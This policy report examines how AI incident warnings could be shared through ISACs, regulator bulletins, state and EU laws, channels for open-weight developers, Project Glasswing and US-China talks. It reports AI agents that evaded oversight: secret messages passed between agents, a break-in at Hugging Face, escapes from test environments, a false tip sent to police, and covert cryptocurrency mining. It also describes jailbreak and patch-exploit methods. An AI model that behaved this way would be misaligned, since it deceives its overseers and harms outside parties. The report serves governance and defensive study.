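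In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT industry's own ISAC, IT-ISAC, welcomed the attention to sharing but objected to a new body and wanted the government to use the existing centres. A bank attacked with the help of AI already has somewhere to report the attack. In January 2025, CISA had also published voluntary procedures for sharing incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, written for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and foreign governments (CISA, 2025).

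Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the AI-ISAC as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he told the same audience the administration wanted to "get that relationship right". No launch was known by early December. CISA may also lack the staff to run another centre, since Daniel says cuts have already led it to send fewer alerts.

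Meanwhile, the government has started other projects that overlap with it. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On 12 November a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which is based on a Reuters story. Outside the government, Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat "fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*.

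These projects mostly concern attackers who use AI and weaknesses in ordinary software. If the AI-ISAC opens as the Action Plan described it, a developer could use it to warn power companies that hackers are misusing its model. To get developers to also report their own models' misconduct, the centre would need rules that the Action Plan doesn't mention, including some protection against reports being used in lawsuits over the incidents they describe.

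## Could governments collect reports and pass the lessons to every developer?

A regulator can require companies to report warnings that an information sharing centre would have to wait for them to volunteer. It can then tell every other company with the same equipment what to check or repair. American regulators have done both for reactors and aircraft for decades. The AI laws passed so far also require reports, but they do little to pass the lessons back to developers.

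### Notices, bulletins and orders

Owners of American nuclear plants must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about certain events, by telephone within hours if they are urgent and in writing within 60 days. NRC staff look for problems that other plants may share, then decide how firmly to raise them.

| Document | What a plant that receives it must do |
|---|---|
| Information notice | Nothing specific, though the NRC expects its staff to consider whether the problem applies to them |
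| Bulletin | Answer in writing, under oath, by a deadline |
| Order | Carry out the measures it sets out |

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The cracks ran around the tubes, so in the worst case a tube could have broken off and left a hole. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the discovery in an information notice on 30 April. On 3 August it sent a bulletin to every American plant with the same general type of reactor, giving owners 30 days to describe their past and planned inspections. The NRC wanted the plants at greatest risk inspected by the end of the year.

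Davis-Besse was one of those plants. Its owner asked to delay the inspection until a shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant sooner, then accepted a mid-February shutdown. The inspection led workers to the hole in the reactor's lid. The owner had given the NRC false information about the lid, and later paid a $5.45 million fine and another $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC alerted other plants within about a week of the discovery, sent a second bulletin on 18 March, and in February 2003 ordered all of them to hold regular inspections.

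The April 2001 notice did not get Davis-Besse's owner to examine the lid properly. The owner did so only after the bulletin, and late, because it then had to commit to a date and could be prosecuted for lying.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can require action immediately. If it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without complying. The FAA normally invites comments first but can skip this step in an emergency. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 over Oregon. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same panel until airlines had inspected them. Alaska and United found loose bolts on other aircraft.

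A regulator can act quickly and still pass on the wrong lesson. Nine days after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It told pilots how to respond to the symptoms but did not name the software that had pushed the aircraft's nose down. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The 737 MAX stayed in service, and in March 2019 another one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

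An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. An order based on Anthropic's first account of its break-ins, which the company revised a month later, would have dealt only with test environments.

Directives would be hard to write for AI in any case. The FAA knows which aircraft share a design, and the manufacturer can usually say which part to replace. Nobody keeps a register of models that deceive their testers, and there may be no known way to stop the deception. A bulletin requires much less knowledge, because the regulator can describe the flaw, attach a test and ask every developer for a signed answer.

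If a regulator had sent such a bulletin on 31 July 2026, the day after Anthropic's disclosure, it would have asked developers whether their test machines had been online by mistake, whether they had searched their records, and what their suppliers had told them. With 30 days to reply, Google would have had to tell the regulator by the end of August about the break-ins Irregular had reported to it. The public learned of them on 18 September.

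### What AI laws send back

| Law | Who receives reports | Deadline | What other developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Nothing guaranteed |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A yearly summary without names |
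| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | A yearly report |

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the European duty. Companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". The code of practice, which most leading developers signed in 2025, fills in the deadlines. Neither text requires the AI Office to warn anyone else. The office has to protect trade secrets, but it could still publish a warning that named no company. On 16 November 2026 it gave the AI Act Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, a survey of technical developments that covered incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A survey like that is much less useful to an engineer than a test to run.

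The AI Office may already be able to send something close to a bulletin through its formal requests for information. It can fine developers for misleading answers to these requests. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that the office sent the first ones on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. A developer asked whether its agents in training had ever left one another messages would also learn that this can happen. But the office can ask only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act, so a request would be an awkward way to spread research findings.

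SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list other developers as recipients. From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly summary that combines incidents and removes names. Developers might spot a trend in it, but an incident reported in February 2027 would not appear until the following year's summary, and by then its developer might have replaced the model. If the office receives only a few reports, it will have to leave out most of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

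New York's law has the shortest general deadline of the three. It also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. Matias and Zhang warn that the law gives some companies reason to avoid reporting, and that the results will be unreliable without common standards for incident reports.

The states will also have little to pass on. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in identical terms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The shared definition is an early example, because any gap in it is in all three states' laws.

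### What the authorities did about the Hugging Face breach

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for compulsory reporting, according to GovAI. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

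Arnold and Llerena think the agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to provoke a real attack. But one break-in that injured no one and did limited financial damage is far less serious than a catastrophe. They object to requiring a company to answer such questions before it has to report, because often only the investigation that a report should prompt can answer them.

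*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the breach reportable in Europe, and OpenAI told the AI Office about it. But future incidents may not qualify, and the limits of the reporting duty are already unclear in practice. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another episode, the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company.

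There is no public sign that either authority warned other developers. California had no compulsory report to pass on. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, but that informs the Commission, not the two companies' rivals.

Official silence about the break-in did little harm, since OpenAI had published the main facts. But rivals did not learn about the earlier signs until August, though OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that an authority should be able to ask, including whether the company had seen anything similar beforehand. If an authority had asked OpenAI that and promptly passed on a truthful answer, rivals could have learned about the messages weeks sooner.

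### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

The federal government moved quickly in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a real State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure from developers and, within days, assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out a reporting process, as Hoefer recounts. On 16 October, the government's standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

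The agencies define a "control incident" much more broadly than California defines its incidents. It occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures, even if they happen in training or affect no outsider. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May would probably have qualified as one or the other. However, an NSA press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", so a company that relied on it could decide that the messages did not count.

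Under the last three of the ten practices, organisations that train, test or deploy AI agents coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies would be responsible for telling rival developers what the government has learned, but they have not yet worked out how. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information among its areas for future work.

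CISA, the cybersecurity agency, has the most practice at issuing warnings. It publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal civilian agencies must fix them by set dates. For private companies, the list is only advice. Unless Congress gave CISA new powers, its warnings about AI agents would not require developers to run tests or reply.

Immediate disclosure could also produce more reports than officials can read. Researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of test escapes may have occurred over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The agencies advise developers to score each incident's severity, but leave a severity scale for later work. Without a shared scale, two companies could rate the same kind of escape quite differently, and officials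 would struggle to decide which reports to read first.

Speed also depends on when a developer notices the incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even a rule requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened the delay by only a few days.

Michael's position in the Department of War is a further problem because officials there may treat reports about hacking or weapons as military secrets. In August, the White House announced a related framework for evaluating what leading AI models can do but did not release it publicly, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

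### Singapore's proposal

At a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot programme in which interested countries and other parties would exchange incident reports. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test how to exchange it securely. They would consider a wider system only after learning what worked.

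Wong's best argument is that most knowledge about the safety of leading models comes from their developers, but governments and businesses that use the models also run into failures. Many of these failures cause no harm and fall below existing reporting thresholds. For example, a hospital in Singapore and a tax office in Norway might see the same agent ignore the same kind of instruction, and neither would recognise a pattern alone.

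The pilot would mainly connect governments, so each government would still need a way to warn the developers in its own country. Confidentiality need not prevent the EU from taking part. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU members exchange confidential information with non-EU countries under suitable agreements.

### Does compulsion bring in better reports?

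A company weighs the cost of reporting against the risk of being caught in silence. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer r, through investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. If it hides the incident, the authority discovers it with probability p, and the developer then pays r plus a fine F. It does better to report only if

r < p(r + F), which means r < pF/(1 − p).

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. If the chance of discovery is 20%, a figure chosen for illustration, the maximum fine gives a developer reason to report only when reporting costs it less than $250,000. A break-in at another company could easily cost more. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion and the same chance of discovery, the maximum fine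 would give reason to report at any cost below €150 million.

But incidents inside a company are hard to discover. If the chance of discovery is only 2%, the expected fine falls to about €12 million in Europe and about $20,000 in California. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at nuclear plants, so an owner who hides an event runs a much larger risk of being caught. Better detection can therefore encourage reporting as much as heavier fines can.

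Heavier fines also don't make reports more detailed. A developer can meet its duty with two lawyer-approved sentences that teach engineers at rival companies nothing. The AI Office, which receives the European reports, also enforces the law. According to act legal, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop the AI Office from using what it learns to open a case. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that companies may also face civil claims and public disclosure of any enforcement action if they fail to report incidents with "high-risk" systems, a separate category under the Act.

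Badly designed reporting duties can even reduce what companies know. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law requires a company to report the results of its risk assessments but sets no minimum requirements for them, the company has an incentive to assess less. They recommend setting such minimums, requiring periodic reports on unreleased models, and asking for a simple first notice in an emergency, followed by a fuller account.

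Confidentiality can make companies more candid in their reports, but it can also keep other developers from learning from them. Some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of the models they use internally. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because those models are often the most capable and the federal government is better placed to deal with threats to national security. They want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies directly. A state could keep the original document confidential and still send out a general description of the flaw and a test for it.

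### Separating learning from punishment

Governments have several ways to learn from a company's mistakes without relying on the official who might fine it.

| Arrangement | Existing example | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how officials may use a report | SafeOCS, whose offshore reports the regulator cannot use for enforcement | Companies must trust the limits to survive a public scandal |
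| A steward that receives the reports | NASA's system for aviation | Companies may simply not report |
| An investigator without power to punish | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Somebody must first notice the incident |
| A safe harbour for early, candid reports | GovAI's proposed trial | Victims may object to leniency |

The NTSB's approach fits serious incidents best. The board can demand evidence after an accident but can't fine anyone or order a repair. Lawyers can't use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, although they can use many of the facts its investigators collect. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends it, even if it rejects the advice. A body that investigates AI incidents could likewise send its findings to every developer and publish their answers. CyberScoop has reported on a bill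 that would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI.

The independent investigations that GovAI recommends would depend on several of its other proposals. A requirement to report near misses in training could have brought the agents' messages to an authority's attention in May, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised their importance.

GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI told it. If the agents had carried a mark that Hugging Face could trace, investigators could have started with the right company's records.

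GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must keep. Logs are especially valuable because investigators need a record of what an agent did as well as its own explanation, which may be unreliable. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators.

An investigator could find the lessons, and a regulator with the NRC's powers could send them to the rest of the industry as a bulletin and demand replies. Separating these roles would let a company speak fairly freely to the investigator, while its rivals would have to respond to the bulletin.

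The NTSB often needs a year or more to decide what caused an accident, but it usually publishes the first facts within about a month. An AI investigator would need to publish its first facts, labeled as provisional, within days, because developers may already be training their next models in the same way as the model under investigation.

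## Would a warning reach open-weight developers and others outside the industry bodies?

A regulator can send a bulletin to every developer it knows of, but warnings that developers share privately go to far fewer companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page still lists the same six companies. Everyone else has to rely on public notices, other groups or personal contacts. A late warning hurts open-weight developers most, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

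### Who is outside?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) admits only companies that can build or deploy leading models at scale, which excludes university groups and most small companies. xAI, the SpaceX-owned maker of Grok, meets that condition but is not a member. Presumably it has not wanted to join, or has not satisfied the FMF on the other two conditions in the *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), which concern a company's safety record and a clear intention to contribute.

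| Outsider | What it could do with a warning | How it would probably hear |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Retrain a model, change its tests or delay a release | Public notices, the government, other industry groups |
| Mistral, Cohere and other mid-sized developers | The same, with fewer safety staff | Public notices, other industry groups |
| Small companies that adapt someone else's model | Add filters, run the test before launch, or switch models | The maker of the original model |
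| University and volunteer research groups | Repeat the test on open-weight models and study the cause | Published papers, friends at the developers |
| People who modify open-weight models at home | Add safeguards, or exploit the flaw | Hosting platforms, public notices |

FMF membership has little to do with whether a company releases open-weight models. Meta, which has released the weights of its Llama models, is a member, and so is Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models in general ability on 3 December, compared with 93 days for the leading open-weight model. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, reports that Cohere signed a letter supporting open-weight models in July, as did most of the biggest AI companies,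 but not Anthropic. A private FMF warning can therefore reach the people who prepare Meta's open-weight releases without reaching Mistral.

Many of the outsiders belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is drafting the SAFE rules for reporting incidents. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists xAI, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face and the open research groups EleutherAI and Nous Research among its first partners. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Alliance and the FMF, but they probably can't pass warnings between them, because the FMF's rules limit what members may do with a rival's information. SAFE could eventually give outsiders their own channel. Under the draft, members should notify customers within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company whose customers have accounts can do that, but an open-weight developer may not know who is running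 its model.

Small companies often build on the same model, which makes some of them easier to reach. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* describes a plan for eight companies, including Mistral, to develop open models with Nvidia, starting with a base model that anyone will be able to build on. A flaw in that model could affect every company that uses it, so a single warning to the team training it could protect them all.

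### How long does a warning stay useful?

The maker of a closed model can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model on the day it learns of a problem. A developer that has released the weights can do none of this for copies that others have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

A warning about a dangerous ability is therefore most useful before an open-weight model has it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by comparing the release dates of open-weight and closed models with similar scores. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step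 attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

The research organisation Epoch AI later tested the newer GLM-5.3 and estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This is higher than AISI's estimate, but Epoch used its own index, so the difference does not show that the gap has widened since July. Both estimates cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying its estimate to other abilities. The window for a warning about biological weapons could be longer or shorter.

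Suppose an open-weight developer needs two months to test its next model for a newly discovered ability and decide what to do. If the gap is four months, the warning has to arrive within

4 − 2 = 2 months

of the closed model's release. If the gap is seven months, it has five. OpenAI's public notice in July 2026 came eight weeks after one of its teams had first noticed the agents' messages, and a similar delay would use up almost all of the shorter window. Some remedies need even more notice. A developer can leave virology papers out of its training data only if it hears of the danger before training starts. For a tendency such as deceiving testers, there may be no window at all, since models that people have already downloaded may have it.

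The next deadline may be close. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra was in use by 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed it among the top models. If open-weight models stay no more than seven months behind, one will be able to break into that network by late May 2027. But AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would repeat the biggest recent jumps.

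A warning may change nothing even if it arrives before release. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Shortly before Moonshot released them, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the best closed models at hacking and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights anyway, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

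Open weights also make it harder for developers to notice new dangers, because they see no logs when someone runs their model on a private computer. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reports to come from everyone who adapts, hosts or uses a model. They cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

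### What a detailed warning gives away

The invented jailbreak described earlier uses a spreadsheet of laboratory supplies to hide a request about growing a virus. Suppose attackers would need ten weeks to discover it themselves, and developers need four weeks to block it.

If the finder publishes the trick at once, closed models are exposed for four weeks. If the finder tells every developer privately and publishes after four weeks, closed models are never exposed, unless someone leaks it. If only FMF members ever hear of it, their models are safe, but attackers can use the trick on everyone else's models from the tenth week until those developers notice. The fix may never reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so for those models, publishing early mainly means the misuse starts sooner.

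But jailbreaks matter less for open-weight models, because users can remove the safety controls completely, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, notes that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a hacking task, AISI simply asked again a few times. Keeping a jailbreak secret therefore mostly protects closed models, along with open-weight models whose users lack the skill to alter them. It is more important to keep secret the methods, such as tools and instructions, that let a model do something dangerous it could not do before, because removing a model's refusals doesn't reveal those methods.

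Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Similarly, a public note that an AI developer has "improved the handling of spreadsheets" could be enough for a capable model to reconstruct the jailbreak the developer fixed. AI developers should therefore word their release notes as carefully as their warnings.

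### Ways to warn widely without publishing everything

The finder could issue a public alert that names the type of flaw but withholds the method, as in coordinated disclosure adapted for AI. Honest outsiders would then know that there is something to ask about, and the finder could give the method to developers that prove their identity. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. Mistral can easily prove that it trains models, but a doctoral student who modifies them is hard to distinguish from an attacker with a university email address.

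A steward or government institute could keep the dangerous prompts and run them on outside developers' models. The developer would learn whether its model failed and roughly why, without receiving the prompts. Open-weight models are especially easy to test this way because the tester can download them without asking anyone. For unreleased models, the developer would have to provide access and trust the tester with its secrets.

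A warning can go to the few platforms, such as Hugging Face, where most people get open-weight models. A platform can put a notice on a model's page, require users to identify themselves before downloading it, take the model down, or contact registered users who have already downloaded it. These steps don't remove existing copies, and a determined attacker will find another site, but they reach the hobbyists and small companies that no industry body knows about.

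Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers are easier to warn, and they can add filters and monitor use much as the owner of a closed model can. Kimi K3's licence requires some of these companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot should know who they are. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt, so Moonshot would probably have to reach them through a public notice.

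These methods work best together. For the spreadsheet jailbreak, the finder could warn developers and commercial hosts privately on the first day, let a steward test the models of anyone it cannot vouch for, and publish a general alert after four weeks. For an error such as giving test machines internet access, little needs to be kept secret, so a public notice on the first day would serve everyone.

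### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a restricted warning on a large scale in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and said it would share what it learned with the whole industry. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers.

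People without access to Mythos could still read Anthropic's 244-page model card, the company's first for a model it was not selling generally, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The main lesson for rival AI developers was Anthropic's public explanation that the model's hacking skill came from its general ability to understand and change complex software. Any developer whose models were improving at programming therefore had reason to test them for hacking, even without access to Mythos.

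Software defenders without access were worse off, since they could not use a description to find flaws in their code. The Hugging Face breach in July shows how much access to a capable model can matter. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed AI tools, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). Nvidia cites this case to argue that defenders need open models. It has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells the chips that run them, but the problem it describes was real.

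### The complaint about exclusion

Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, argues that Glasswing may violate the Sherman Act. The partners exchange technical information in private and might together amount to a group that refuses to deal with outsiders. Google can secure its browser before smaller rivals can secure theirs, and CrowdStrike has a tool that smaller security companies lack. OpenAI and Meta were not partners either, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided who ran critical infrastructure. She also suggests the warning may have been partly marketing, since OpenAI once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and little harm followed its release.

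The legal complaint looks weaker than the commercial one, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. Singh would have a much stronger case if the partners had helped decide whom to exclude. The 2015 cybersecurity Act probably protects the partners when they exchange information about software flaws, as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

Outsiders also benefit when partners repair widely used software. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many smaller browsers share open-source code with Google's Chrome and receive its repairs, though they may get them later. The Firefox test shows what an attacker can do in the meantime.

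Anthropic has partly explained how it selects partners. It estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and each partner has to meet its security requirements. This is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it favours companies that are already large. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers to need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 partners make up one in a thousand.

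The programmer Simon Willison defended the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted that the danger had been so great. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that he saw little public sign of harm more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, which he thinks reached Mythos's level. Then a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it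 and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

Glasswing's partners had been repairing software for months before GLM-5.3 appeared, so the first month may have been quiet because the warning worked, not because it was unnecessary.

Singh suggests asking the Justice Department to review such projects, including how long the exclusivity lasts. A natural point to end it is when open-weight models catch up. Restricting access to a closed model keeps a dangerous skill from attackers only until anyone can download a model that is equally good at hacking. After that, the restriction mainly puts smaller defenders without access at a disadvantage.

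## Can American and Chinese developers warn each other?

Many of the open-weight developers that don't receive private warnings are Chinese. Chinese and American developers can read what the other side publishes, but there is no public sign that a developer in either country has privately sent a safety warning to one in the other. In November 2026, the American and Chinese governments were still setting up a line for alerts about serious incidents.

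### What has passed through each channel

| Channel | What it has carried |
|---|---|
| Published papers and model reports | Incidents and dangerous findings, in both directions |
| Seoul commitments of 2024 | Principles |
| Chinese industry's safety commitments of 2024 | Principles |
| Scientists' dialogues | Principles and shared vocabulary |
| China's AI safety network | Research priorities; no known incident |
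| Government talks | Principles and a promised alert channel; no known alert |

The best example of a published warning came from China. On December 31, 2025, a research team linked to Alibaba released a paper about training an AI agent called ROME. During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic leaving the team's servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but then found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to do either.

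That was more than four months before OpenAI's agents began getting round their restrictions in May 2026. Anyone training agents could have learned from it to watch for traffic leaving the servers. But the episode took up a small part of a paper about training methods, and the press noticed it only in March. It is not known whether the people responsible for OpenAI's or Anthropic's test environments read it.

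The other channels have produced mostly promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies committed to publish safety frameworks and to work towards sharing information. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed initially, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed similar commitments in China. Neither document created a way for developers to send each other warnings.

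American and Chinese scientists meet more often than the two countries' AI companies do. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023, senior Chinese and Western researchers agreed on "red lines" such as AI that copies itself without permission. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has worked with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The two have produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which helps when two sides must agree on what an "incident" is. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that this kind of research cooperation intensified while policy cooperation broke down. But scientists at these dialogues usually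 have no access to a company's logs and no authority to disclose them.

An American institute with a warning for China would not know which Chinese body to contact. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing universities, laboratories and state bodies, as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Chinese researchers have helped foreign colleagues set research priorities, for example at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, but China was not among the founding members of the international network of safety institutes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts CnAISDA among at least nine Chinese bodies with a stake in AI safety and finds that none yet has clear authority to evaluate the risks from leading models.

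### The promised alert channel

The two governments held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then let the talks lapse. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks. The American side proposed at that session that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

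Later that month the leaders agreed to set up a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The White House did say that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

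On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, or what the recipient should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. The clearest result was a principle that humans should take part in major military decisions, which Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders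 were due to meet again in mid-December.

The channel is mainly meant to prevent a war. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts describe an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which would leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A quick message saying "this was our agent, and nobody ordered it" could be very valuable. But it would do little to help an engineer at Moonshot AI who needs to know how an agent escaped. To help developers, the government receiving the alert would have to pass it on to them, and neither government has said it would.

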